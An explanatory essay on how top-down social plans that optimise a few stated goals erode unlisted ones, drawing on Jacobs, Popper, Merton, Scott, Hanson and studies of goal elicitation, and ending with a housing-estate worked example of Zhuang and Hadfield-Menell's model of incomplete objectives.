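# Utopian social design and hidden goals: what a top-down plan omits when it optimises stated objectives

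## Utopian design, stated goals and hidden goals

A utopian design is a plan for rebuilding a society, a city or an institution to match an ideal. The word comes from *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More's account of an imaginary island commonwealth, but it now also covers real attempts such as planned economies, new towns and model housing estates. Such plans are usually top-down, meaning a few people draw them up for many others who have not yet lived under them. The planners write down a few stated goals, such as sanitary housing or full employment, and both they and their critics judge the result by those goals. A hidden goal is something people value that the design does not name, often because nobody thought to mention it.

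After the Second World War, New York City replaced tenement blocks in East Harlem with public housing projects that had space set aside for residents to meet. In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities*, the journalist Jane Jacobs (1961) cites a Mr. W—, who had noticed fewer people on the streets afterwards and blamed a shortage of places to gather. He added that the Parents Association had been very strong before the projects went up and now had very few active members. Jacobs thought he was wrong about the shortage. The project had at least as much space as before for what planners regarded as constructive socialising, but it lacked bars, candy stores, restaurants and hole-in-the-wall bodegas.

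Residents lost the bodegas and, with them, what Jacobs calls casual public trust, which grows among people who nod to each other across a counter without taking on private commitments. She thinks no institution can create it deliberately. She saw it on one side of a wide East Harlem street but not on the other, although residents on both sides had roughly the same incomes. This is one writer's observation, and the two sides may have differed in ways she did not record. Planners probably did not oppose trust between neighbours, but it was not in their brief.

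The brief did include important goals. *Where the Sidewalk Ends*, in the New York Review of Architecture, argues that a reader can finish Jacobs's book without grasping how bad the city's postwar housing crisis was, when the vacancy rate fell to 0.8 percent and hundreds of thousands of homes lacked heat and private toilets. A fair account of the projects has to include the toilets they provided as well as the candy stores they left out.

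### The argument in outline

The general worry about utopian design rests on three claims.

1. Every design names a few goals.
2. The people who will live under it hold many.
3. The effort that goes into the named goals comes partly out of the others.

If all three hold, a plan that strongly optimises the goals on its list will tend to wear away things that are not on it, even when the planners are competent and kind and everybody agrees with every goal.

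That designs name few goals and people hold many is close to a truism. A brief has to be short enough for an architect to draw from and a committee to check. The claim about effort carries the weight, and it is a claim about scarcity. A ground floor full of laundry machines has no room for a bodega, and money that pays for lifts cannot also pay for benches. (Computer scientists have since given this claim a mathematical form, in a model of an agent that optimises only some of the things a person values.)

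Stated and hidden goals conflict only partly. When some resources are unused, planners can advance one goal without setting back another. They can also advance both kinds at once, since a warm flat with its own bathroom probably helps with privacy and self-respect, whether or not the housing authority listed those as goals.

A well-known British case shows both the loss and the unplanned gain. In the 1950s the sociologists Young and Willmott followed families who had moved from Bethnal Green, in the East End of London, to a new estate in Essex that they called Greenleigh. Before the move, the average husband in their sample of 39 saw a relative 15 times a week. On the estate, they found families isolated, by Bethnal Green standards, from kin and apparently from fellow residents too. The loss was practical as well as social. Housing departments do not count living near relatives among their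 outputs, but Young recalls in Prospect's *Family and kinship revisited* that the old kin networks had provided informal care on a huge scale, and that families by and large looked after their own old people.

But the new houses were far better than the overcrowded, dilapidated ones the families had left. The Fabian Society's *Family and Kinship in East London revisited* says that most people wanted to go, for a front door of their own and a cleaner, safer place to bring up children. Young and Willmott had reported that most wanted to stay in the East End, but they based this on 41 families. If the Fabian account is right, the loss of kin was real but many movers would have accepted it anyway. So the three-step argument is about where a plan's losses are likely to fall, and it does not settle whether the bargain as a whole was a bad one.

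### Popper's two kinds of engineer

The standard vocabulary for this kind of planning comes from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He had already drawn the central contrast in a 1940 lecture. *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) recommends that lecture to programmers who want to scrap a working system and start again.

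According to *The Open Society*, Utopian engineering starts from the plausible principle that rational action needs a definite end. The Utopian engineer must therefore first settle the ultimate political aim, the ideal state, then draw up a blueprint of it, at least in broad outline, and only then choose the means and plan the action. *The Poverty of Historicism* adds that Utopian engineering aims at remodelling the "whole of society" to fit "a definite plan or blueprint", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

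The piecemeal engineer, by contrast, works by "searching for, and fighting against, the greatest and most urgent evils of society", according to a passage of *The Open Society* quoted in Alexander's *We can work it out* (2024). Piecemeal engineers still use blueprints, but for single institutions, such as unemployment insurance, arbitration courts or a school reform. *The Poverty of Historicism* has a matching definition, reproduced in Baruch's *Popper on Utilizing Knowledge*. Piecemeal engineers may cherish ideals for society as a whole, but they do not believe in redesigning it as a whole, and they pursue their ends by "small adjustments and re-adjustments which can be continually improved upon".

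Popper's utopian and piecemeal engineers can both have ideals, but they differ in what they do first and how much they change at a time. Even that line is blurry in practice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal while he was writing these books. Few later readers would agree with him. Alexander calls the pair a false dichotomy, because a reformer can work on a whole set of entangled problems without trying to reconstruct society. It seems safest to treat the two engineers as the ends of a scale.

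Popper's chief objection to Utopian engineering was that nobody has enough experience to foresee the effects of so large a change. His definitions of Utopian and piecemeal engineering don't mention how many stated goals a plan has. A piecemeal reform of health insurance also has only a few stated goals and can damage something they leave out. A larger change, though, will have removed more of the old arrangement by the time somebody notices the loss.

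### Why a goal stays off the list

Goals go unlisted for different reasons, and the reason decides what would have put them on.

Some goals are hidden only because people forgot to state them. A family redoing its kitchen lists cupboards, worktops and light, then finds in the first week that the children used to do their homework at the table it has thrown out. Everyone would have agreed that this mattered if anyone had mentioned it, and a checklist or a second conversation would have been enough to bring it up.

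Some goals stay hidden because people take them for granted. If a planner asked what a pavement is for, most of us would say walking. Jacobs pointed out that sidewalks "serve many purposes besides carrying pedestrians", and that these other uses are at least as basic as circulation to a city that works properly. For example, a parent may let a child play outside every afternoon because a shopkeeper will keep an eye out. The arrangement is so steady that the parent does not think of it as something a plan could take away, and probably will not mention it in a questionnaire about housing needs.

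People can also know exactly what they want but have no way to measure it. Alexander recounts that in 1957 Nikita Khrushchev demanded to know why Soviet sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers so heavy that they threatened to come out of the ceiling. Planners had been judging success by the quantity of raw materials that factories used, and the easiest way to use more was to make everything larger. Everyone involved presumably knew what a decent sofa was like, but comfort is much harder to measure than the quantity of materials.

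People also have goals they would rather not admit. Simler and Hanson (2017), in *The Elephant in the Brain*, argue that respected institutions, including hospitals and charities, "serve covert agendas alongside their official ones". For example, a hospital donor may like to see the family name on the wall. A charity that scraps plaques and gala dinners to spend more on patients may then have less to spend. Hanson, in *What Hidden Motives Imply*, argues more generally that reforms built on stated motives should typically fail to motivate people unless reformers find a version that also serves the real motives. He deduces this from the assumption that our actual motives often differ from the ones we endorse. He does not test it there, and he grants that stated motives have some influence. Asking people about their motives will not help much, because they will give the respectable one.

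This kind of concealment is different from a reformer's private agenda. Faguet describes politicians who decentralise a government or change an electoral system to weaken the opposition, and who hide that purpose from the public. With the donor's pride, the public hides the purpose from the designer, and sometimes from itself.

Finally, people have some goals that nobody has noticed yet. An office worker who starts working from home may take a month to realise that the tedious train ride used to separate the day's work from the evening. No interview before the change would have revealed this, because the worker did not know it. People tend to discover such goals when they lose something they had relied on, or when they compare themselves with somebody who still has it.

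### Latent functions

In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), the sociologist Robert K. Merton distinguished the useful effects of a practice that its participants intend and recognise, which he called manifest functions, from those they neither intend nor recognise, which he called latent functions. His best-known illustration is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona. Its manifest function is to bring rain, and an observer who checks only the weather will dismiss it as superstition. But the ceremony also gathers the scattered members of a group for a common activity, which strengthens the group whether or not it rains.

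Merton wrote that trying to change an institution without regard to both its manifest and latent functions is "social ritual rather than social engineering". His main case was the American political machine, the corrupt party organisation whose local agents also gave poor families quick help without paperwork. Reformers who abolish the machine without replacing that help should expect the machine, or something like it, to come back.

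A latent function is not always a hidden goal, though. A function is an effect, which can hold a group together without being good for the people in it. For example, a custom might keep younger sons poor and the family estate intact without anyone noticing. This is a latent function in Merton's sense, but the younger sons might not miss it if it ended. An unnoticed effect is a hidden goal only if the people it affects would want to keep it once they knew about it.

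### Two neighbouring problems

Plans go wrong for many reasons, and two of them are easy to mistake for a missing goal.

Some plans fail because the planners hold a false belief about means. Soviet planners told funeral directors how many coffins to make, based on predicted deaths. In Alexander's illustration, if 800 people died in an area whose plan called for 1,000 coffins, the workshops still had to make the other 200. The planners had stated a goal everyone shared, having enough coffins, but their rule for reaching it was stupid. A better forecast or permission to stop would have fixed the problem. By contrast, when a plan harms a hidden goal, the planners may have met every target they set, so their own accounts show no sign of trouble.

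Open disagreement about ends is a different problem from hidden goals. If half a town wants a bypass and the other half wants the meadow, both goals are already stated. The town needs a vote or a bargain, and searching for missing aims won't settle the matter. Isaiah Berlin wrote that "where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means", a line that Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, places at the head of a chapter on Popper. Berlin was describing the faith of people who hope to turn politics into engineering. Hidden goals are a problem for that faith even when ends are agreed, because people can agree on every end in a list that is incomplete.

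Hidden goals are a problem for Popper too. On Cornelissen's reading, Popper has citizens choose the ends, and the piecemeal engineer then asks whether an institution serves those ends well. Cornelissen objects that Popper cannot explain, within his strict separation of facts from decisions, how anybody reasons about ends at all. A more mundane problem is that this division of labour works only if citizens can give the engineer a full list of their goals. They can't or won't list goals they have forgotten, can't measure, find embarrassing or haven't noticed.

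Popper came close to the idea of hidden goals in a later example, which Baruch quotes. Henry Ford asked how to provide transport across the vast spaces of the United States, and his answer was a cheap car. This created the new problem of finding roads and parking places. For Popper, this was how knowledge grows, with each solution raising the next problem. Someone who had liked a quiet street might instead have described quiet as a goal that nobody had listed until the cars arrived.

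How strongly the omission of hidden goals counts against ambitious plans depends on three questions. The first is whether designers tend to omit the same sorts of goal. If they do, critics can say in advance where to look, but if the omissions are random, critics can do little more than urge caution. The second is whether gradual cultural change avoids the problem. Customs that spread by copying and trial don't start from a list of goals that could be incomplete, but whatever decides which customs survive may not be what people value. The third is whether feedback can do better than planning. Tenants who complain, voters who turn against the council and families who move away all reveal something the plan left out, provided that somebody is listening and that people notice the loss while it can still be reversed.

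## How goals are left out before the design begins

A list of stated goals is likely to leave out some kinds of goal more often than others. A goal gets into the brief only if somebody thinks of it, finds a way to record it and is willing to say it aloud, and if the person who drafts the final list agrees that it belongs there.

### Forgetting one's own goals

The best evidence on forgetting goals comes from people making decisions for themselves, when their goals should be easiest to recall. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then saw a master list of about thirty objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. A ticked objective with no match was a goal the student held but had failed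 to list unaided.

The researchers did this with three groups. The figures are averages per student.

| Decision | Students counted | Goals ticked | Already on own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA programme (full-time students, looking back) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA programme (weekend executive students, looking back) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
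| Choosing a summer internship (still deciding) | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

All three groups missed slightly more than half of the goals they later ticked. The result is most striking for the internship group, because those students were looking for internships at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people, yet they did no better than students who had filled in a form at a charity event.

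The internship students rated the goals they had missed almost as important as the ones they had written down, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. Among the executive students, 35 percent had not written down the goal they ranked first a week later.

The master list may have created some of the goals it was supposed to reveal. A student who sees "helps me develop my leadership skills" may tick it because leaving it blank feels odd. Bond and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous and that people would be unlikely to rate padding as highly important. They also asked the internship students to rate an invented objective, mentoring other employees, and a real one that only five students had ticked. The averages were 2.9 and 4.7 respectively, so the students were not giving high marks to everything. But few of them had chosen either item, so the low marks are weak evidence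 about whether ticking a goal inflates its importance.

A better test would compare how well people's choices are predicted by the goals they write in their own words and by the goals they tick on a list. Wekhof (2026), in *Open- versus Closed-Ended Elicitation in Surveys*, has registered such a comparison with 3,059 retail investors in Switzerland. About half described their priorities in their own words before seeing a checklist, and the rest started with the checklist. Everyone then made a hypothetical choice between two portfolios that differed in sustainability and fees. The registration reports no results.

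Two other features of the 2008 studies probably make the omissions look smaller than they were. Students were generous in matching their own lists to the master list. One, for example, counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts. Also, goals missing from the master list could not be counted as omissions.

Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgetting goals leads to worse decisions. A student who forgot half of their goals might still have picked the same internship.

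They also describe how Keeney helped the disc-drive maker Seagate Technology in 1995 to set objectives for a software business that it had assembled from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about groups they might have overlooked, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific goals. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 percent, and only one had named more than half. When the managers saw the combined list, they agreed that it described what the company wanted.

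This is weaker evidence than the student studies, since a group of managers approving a chart is not the same as each manager endorsing every goal on it. But it does show which goals were left out. All 12 executives named something about building a good software organisation, but only one named any goal concerning society at large, although society was among the topics Keeney raised.

### Which prompts bring goals back

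To find out why people miss so many goals, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, first asked students who had just done so when considering which poster to buy for a room. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49 percent described thinking too narrowly, for instance by fixing on a few aspects of the poster, and another 36 percent said they had not thought hard enough.

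The researchers then checked their 2008 data for signs of narrow thinking. They sorted the goals on each master list into four groups. The groups for internships included job offers after graduation and psychological benefits during the summer. The researchers reasoned that if students forgot goals at random, they should have recalled the same share of every group. Instead, the full-time MBA students recalled 2.60 goals from their best-covered group, where the random model predicted 1.84, and 0.58 from their worst-covered group, where it predicted 1.36.

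This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers ranked the groups separately for each student by how many goals that student had recalled, and random forgetting would also leave every student with a best and a worst group. With averages like these, chance alone would produce roughly two and a half recalled goals in the best group and half a goal in the worst. The studies clearly show that people forget many goals, but the evidence that they forget them in clumps comes mostly from what people say about their own thinking.

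The 2010 experiments are more useful on remedies. In one, 158 MBA students listed their goals for choosing a school. Some got blank lines, some got headings such as "personal costs", and some got four sample goals. Students with headings wrote longer lists than those with blank lines, but both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 goals they had missed. Students with samples did worse, recognising 10.8 missed goals. The samples were all about quality or standing (school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing course), so they may have steered students towards that sort of goal. A more varied set might have done less harm.

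In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 goals for choosing an internship and then got one of six prompts to add more.

- A request to review the list and add anything missing produced 0.55 extra goals on average, and four students in five added nothing.
- A warning that people typically miss more than half of their goals, and that the missed ones matter just as much, produced 2.77.
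- The same warning with a request for at least three, six or nine more produced 3.08, 3.90 and 4.87.
- The warning with category headings produced 3.56, which was not reliably better than the warning alone.

Students rated the added goals about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), so the additions do not seem to have been padding. A planner who ends a public meeting by asking whether anything is missing is using something close to the weakest prompt. Opening with a draft list of aims may be worse still, if a draft has the same effect as the four samples.

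Keeney is an author of both of these papers and of *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015), which found that people also come up with fewer than half of their options, at least when the options are not obvious. The closest thing to an independent replication is *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019), a study of 71 stakeholders in five decisions about regional wastewater systems in Switzerland. Simple brainstorming produced an average of 3.3 goals, and a master list raised this to 12. Neither category headings nor taking another person's perspective helped substantially.

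Haag and colleagues also found that five to nine people were enough to produce all 30 to 38 distinct goals in each case, which suggests that a planner with a small budget could consult only a few people. The low number may partly reflect the master list, because people choosing from the same list soon run out of new goals to select.

### Goals that do not fit the form

Planners' records may leave out a goal even when somebody remembers it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean how easily an official can read a society from a distance. Standard weights, fixed surnames and maps of who owns which plot make a society more legible. States want legibility so that they can tax, conscript and plan.

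Scott asks readers to imagine a village in which each family farms certain plots during the main growing season. After the harvest, the plots become common land where any family may graze its animals. A family owns the trees it has planted, wherever they stand, but fallen fruit belongs to whoever picks it up. The villagers all understand these rules, but a clerk with a land register has to write one owner's name beside each plot, so officials in the capital never learn of the neighbours' claims to grazing and fallen fruit.

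According to Scott, officials produce facts of this sort by choosing a common unit or category, assigning every case to it and counting, and then adding up the counts. Each step discards something that made one case different from another. The written record that remains describes the cases at a single date and covers only what interested officials when they designed the form. It works well for comparing a thousand villages, which is what officials need it for.

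Some things are illegible because they are hard for anyone to measure, such as the comfort of a sofa. The villagers could say exactly who may graze what and when, but their arrangement is illegible because the next village has a different one, and a register of every local rule would be no use for comparison.

Counting also helps get goals into a plan. Postwar New York could make heating and private toilets a priority partly because somebody could count the homes without them, and tenants in cold flats benefit when officials can do this. Some goals that seem unmeasurable can be measured. Young and Willmott counted how often husbands in Bethnal Green saw their relatives, and a housing department could have done the same before it moved anybody. But people tend to measure what they already care about, so a goal left out at the start is likely to stay out.

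The damage gets worse when officials rebuild a place to match their records, as in Scott's example of German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with trees planted in rows that were easy to count.

### Goals that people will not admit

People may remember a goal and still prefer not to write it down. Simler and Hanson claim in *The Elephant in the Brain* that whole institutions depend on such goals. In *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Hanson says that he and Simler searched for these goals by taking the usual explanation of an institution, collecting facts it has trouble explaining, and looking for another motive that would explain them better.

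With schooling, the usual story is that students go to learn things that will make them better workers and citizens. Hanson lists several facts that sit badly with this:

- Students forget most of what they learn, and most of what they remember is not very useful.
- Bartenders with a college degree earn more than bartenders who stopped at high school.
- The final year of high school or college raises pay by about three times as much as other years, although students do not learn more in it.
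- When Hanson worked near Stanford University, he often sat in on classes without registering or paying. Nobody minded, and one professor wrote him a letter of recommendation.

Hanson favours the economist Bryan Caplan's explanation that students attend school or college mainly to show employers and others how clever, conscientious and conformist they are. Someone who learns by sitting in on lectures for free gets no diploma to certify these traits. Hanson adds that schools let students meet partners, look after children, accustom people to modern workplaces and give governments a channel for propaganda. He does not deny that some learning happens. He compares the official story to the excuse that the dog ate one's homework, which works only because dogs sometimes do eat homework.

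He thinks people hide these motives because human groups judge conduct by its motive. Hitting someone, for example, is forgivable only if it was an accident. So it helps to have a good explanation of one's reasons ready, and to believe it.

The extra pay for the final year is the strongest of these facts, but it is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. People who finish a degree may differ from dropouts in persistence or family circumstances, and they might have earned more anyway. The premium also reflects what employers pay for, so a student who cared only about learning would receive it too. Most people who don't attend Stanford's free classes probably have jobs or live elsewhere.

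Students are also fairly open about wanting a credential. In the 2008 studies of MBA students, several participants wrote "school ranking" on their forms without prompting, and the master list for internships included enhancing one's résumé and the pride of landing a prestigious place. Hanson says that people are franker in a bar than on a stage, and that their frankness varies with how sacred a subject is to them. If so, much of the filtering happens when private wishes are turned into official aims. An education ministry can hardly publish a mission statement that lists sorting students by ability as its first aim and looking after children while their parents work as its second. A reformer who took the published statement at face value might replace the school day with two hours of excellent online lessons and fail to anticipate the parents' anger.

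A common objection to arguments like Hanson's is that anyone can find a hidden motive for almost any behaviour after the fact. Wiblin and Harris introduce the interview with the death of Charles II of England in 1685. His physicians made him swallow a toxic metal, blistered his scalp and attached pigeon droppings to his feet. Hanson suspects that, besides whatever they believed about medicine, they needed everyone to see how much they cared. He may be right, but if they had done almost nothing, somebody could have said that they wanted to avoid blame for killing a king. The same objection applies to explanations of schooling. The available motives include showing off, courtship, childcare, workplace discipline and propaganda, and it is hard to think of a fact about schools that none of them would fit.

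A theory of hidden motives would be more convincing if it made predictions, and in September 2026 Hanson tried to derive some. He argued that reforms built on stated motives will fail to motivate people, and that talk should become vaguer and more metaphorical as it approaches a hidden motive. Ignorance would also make talk vague, but then the talk should get clearer as people understand the subject better. Hanson's impression is that this does not happen.

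The claim about reform has a similar gap. Hanson told Wiblin that large improvements to social institutions sit unused for decades, while engineers are eager for small improvements. Wiblin suggested that the ideas might be worse than they look, or that they might threaten powerful people. Hanson rejected both explanations and blamed hidden motives. In a fair test, someone, probably not Hanson, would sort fields by how openly people in them admit their motives, and then compare how quickly each field adopts reforms that have worked in trials.

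But the objection applies mainly to the strong version of the theory, in which the hidden motive is the main one. A weaker claim is enough to explain gaps in a list of stated goals, namely that the people who helped to write it had some motives they would not make public and left them out. This does not settle whether a designer should serve such motives.

### Who writes the list

Whoever turns all these goals into a document will think of their own aims most easily and find them the most reasonable. The Seagate interviews give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The longest list from any one executive had 23 of the 39 goals that the managers later accepted. A mission drafted by that executive alone would have lacked at least 16 of them, and one drafted by the executive with the shortest list would have lacked 31. The interviews don't show whether executives left goals out because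 they favoured their own or because they forgot the others, but employees working under the mission would have felt the gaps either way.

Imagined societies show their authors' preferences more clearly. *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes an ideal community whose members work about four hours a day and spend their leisure on music, literature, chess and tennis. These look a lot like the pastimes a professor would choose. Counsellors supervise everyone's behaviour and help them follow a code of self-control. Personal thanks are taboo because credit should go to the community.

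In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the novel *Walden Two* to ask why nearly every description of a utopia puts readers off. He thinks each feature of the novel's community sounds like an improvement on its own, at least until the customs get strange, but together they make him picture fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He blames three qualities that descriptions of utopia tend to have.

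Descriptions of utopias sound dull because they leave out conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships from struggling with things. They sound homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of life in detail, and each appeals to only a small fraction of people. Thomas More's island has 54 cities, all with the same customs and laws, and built to the same plan as far as the ground allows. Utopias sound alien because they leave out many things that people value about their present lives but cannot easily name.

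Karnofsky had tested this a few years earlier. He collected descriptions of utopia from existing books, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people through an online polling service to rate them on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated description was of a world where people were free to do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. A utopia built around government did very badly, which surprised him because most of the respondents were on the political left.

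The respondents were much keener on single improvements. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each scored 4.5 or higher. Part of the difference may be arithmetic. If a plan has ten independent features and a reader has a 90 percent chance of liking each one, the chance of liking all ten is only about 35 percent. But a single improvement also leaves everything else as it was. A reader who imagines today's world without hunger can keep the corner shop, the evening class and the difficult relatives without having to think of them, whereas a reader of *Walden Two* gets only what Skinner thought to include.

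This survey is weak evidence. The respondents were not a random sample of any population, and Karnofsky wrote some of the descriptions himself, so the government utopia may have done badly because he described it clumsily. The winning description also promised that everyone would be happy and able to afford whatever they wanted, which has little to do with freedom. But a version without that promise still came third, so the promise was probably not the whole attraction.

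The main caveat is that respondents rated paragraphs without having lived in the societies described. Karnofsky thinks the trouble lies in describing utopia and that a much better world is still possible. He points out that a description of the present might well have horrified people a thousand years ago, although he thinks the world has probably got much better since. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that life in these utopias would be bad, and better evidence that a written description leaves out a lot of what readers care about.

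### Which way the list leans

Suppose a county wants to merge three village schools into one new building. Its list of goals will probably include exam results, cost per pupil, the condition of the roof and the length of the bus ride.

When people list goals, they tend to forget the ones that differ in kind from those they thought of first. A committee that begins with teaching will think of more goals related to teaching, and may never consider that one village uses its school hall for weddings. The evidence for this bias is weaker than the evidence that people forget many goals, but the Seagate executives, who thought readily about their own organisation and hardly at all about society, fit the pattern.

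Measurement biases the list of goals towards things that are the same in every village and stable enough to count, such as pupils, roofs and miles. It works against local arrangements, such as a caretaker leaving the playground unlocked on summer evenings.

People are reluctant to admit some of their motives, so the list of goals tilts towards what sounds respectable. Parents at a public meeting will talk about education, but they are less likely to say that they need somebody to look after the children until half past three, or that they would rather not mix with the families from the next village.

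Because the county writes the list of goals, the list favours one model of school for everybody and the county's own concerns, such as buildings that are cheap to maintain.

These tilts often work against the same goals, especially small local conveniences that nobody is proud of, so correcting one tilt may not be enough. The overlap is also some evidence that designers tend to omit the same sorts of goal, and critics can check for those before building starts. An anonymous form with a long checklist would probably recover the weddings and the childcare, but the unlocked playground would get onto the list only if somebody from that village mentioned it. The county would then have to decide whether to care about something that happens in only one of its schools.

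## How optimising a partial list of goals harms the rest

Planners harm a goal they left off the list when they take something it depends on, such as a hall, money or a caretaker's evenings, without counting the loss. Leaving the goal off the list does not by itself harm it. If a county replaces a village school and forgets that the village holds weddings in the school hall, the weddings may carry on in the new building or move to the pub.

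### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes mathematically how optimising a partial list of goals harms the rest. The paper is about AI systems whose designers can specify only part of what they want, but its argument applies equally well to a housing department.

The modelled world has L attributes, each a separate thing that somebody values. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and a higher number is always better. Each attribute k has a floor, bₖ, the lowest value it can take.

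Resources limit which states are possible. A constraint function C(s) represents this limit, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function rises whenever any attribute rises, so every improvement uses resources. A planner can raise one attribute without lowering another until C(s) reaches zero, after which raising one requires lowering another.

The true utility, U(s), measures how good a state s is, counting all L attributes, and it rises with each of them. The designer cannot write U down in full, so they hand over a proxy objective, Ũ, that depends on only J of those attributes, where J is smaller than L. These J attributes are the stated goals and the rest are hidden. Whoever carries out the plan then moves the world through feasible states until Ũ is as high as it can go. This can harm the hidden goals even if that person has nothing against them, because the hidden goals do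 not count towards Ũ.

### A housing estate with four goals

The example that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give concerns a website that ranks posts, but its arithmetic can also describe a housing estate. Suppose that residents care equally about four things:

- A, the condition of the flats
- B, the number of flats
- C, having relatives nearby
- D, the life of the street

True utility is U = A + B + C + D, and resources limit the estate to states where A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. (C alone is the goal about relatives, and C(s) is the constraint, here the sum of the squares minus 100.) Because of the squares, each further improvement in a goal uses more resources than the last. Raising A from 2 to 3 uses 5 units, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. No goal can fall below 0. The housing authority's brief names only A and B, so its proxy objective is A + B.

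The old neighbourhood has bad housing and a strong community. Its state is (2, 2, 6, 6), which uses 80 of the 100 units and gives a total of 16. Suppose the authority improves A and B by equal amounts, and uses the 20 spare units before it takes any from C or D.

| Stage | State (A, B, C, D) | Stated goals, A + B | Hidden goals, C + D | Total, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old neighbourhood | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 12 | 16 |
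| Slack used up | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.48 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Highest total | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Back to the old total | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest score on the brief | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 0 | 14.14 |

The residents lose nothing in the first improvement. Next, they give up 2 units of relatives and street life for about 2.5 units of better housing, a trade that many of the families who moved from Bethnal Green to Essex might have accepted. After (5, 5, 5, 5), they lose more than they gain. In the last step, the stated goals improve by 1 percent, from 14 to 14.14, while the total drops by about 12 percent, from 16 to 14.14.

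Nothing in the authority's own figures would show this, because A + B goes up at every stage.

To explain the turning point, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly how much utility people get from one more unit of resources spent on it. On the estate, a goal at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). At the start this is 1/4 for the condition of the flats and 1/12 for relatives nearby, so resources do three times as much good in housing, and the authority was right to put housing first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal. At (7, 7, 1, 1), a unit of resources would do seven times as much good spent on relatives or the street as on either of the other two goals. So priorities that are right when a brief is written can be wrong ten years later.

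### What the theorems prove

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the process settles at a final state s*, every hidden goal is at its lowest possible value there, meaning s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out.

To prove this, suppose that some hidden goal were still above its floor in the final state. The optimiser could lower it by a small amount ε. Because C(s) rises with every attribute, this would free resources that the optimiser could use to raise a stated goal by a small amount δ. The new state would be feasible and would score higher on Ũ, so the old state could not have been the final one. This is why the housing authority does not stop at (7, 7, 1, 1), where it can still build more flats by reducing street life a little further.

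The theorem covers any partial list and any route to the final state, but it doesn't show whether that state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that the final state may even be the best one. If residents barely cared about the street, a planner who knew everything might also have sacrificed it.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimising a partial list of goals can reduce true utility without limit. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with U(s) ≥ u must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any partial list, any u, however low, and any goal missing from the list, optimising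 the list eventually pushes true utility down to u or below, provided the missing goal's floor is low enough.

The estate example cannot show an unlimited loss, because each goal has a floor of 0 and so the total can never be negative. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a two-goal example that can, once we lower its floor. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with U = x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the planner maximises happiness alone.

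- If beauty cannot fall below 0, happiness reaches 4.25 and the total is also 4.25.
- If beauty can fall to −10, happiness reaches 4.32 and the total is −5.68.
- If beauty can fall to −100, happiness is still 4.32 to two decimal places, and the total is −95.68.

The planner keeps accepting enormous losses of beauty in return for gains in happiness that would be too small to measure.

This happens because the exchange keeps getting worse, but it doesn't in every case. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y. A planner who maximises y gives up one unit of x for each unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so true utility always rises. The compactness condition fails here and optimisation does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if, along with some technical assumptions, the sensitivity of each attribute falls towards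 zero as the attribute rises. This seems true of most social goals. For example, the third improvement to a bathroom usually matters less than the first and costs more.

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak to show that people actually lose, and also too strong. If his happiness planner starts at (2, 2) and beauty has a floor of 0, the condition holds, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it cannot hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, and a partial list can still do damage in a world that has a worst possible state.

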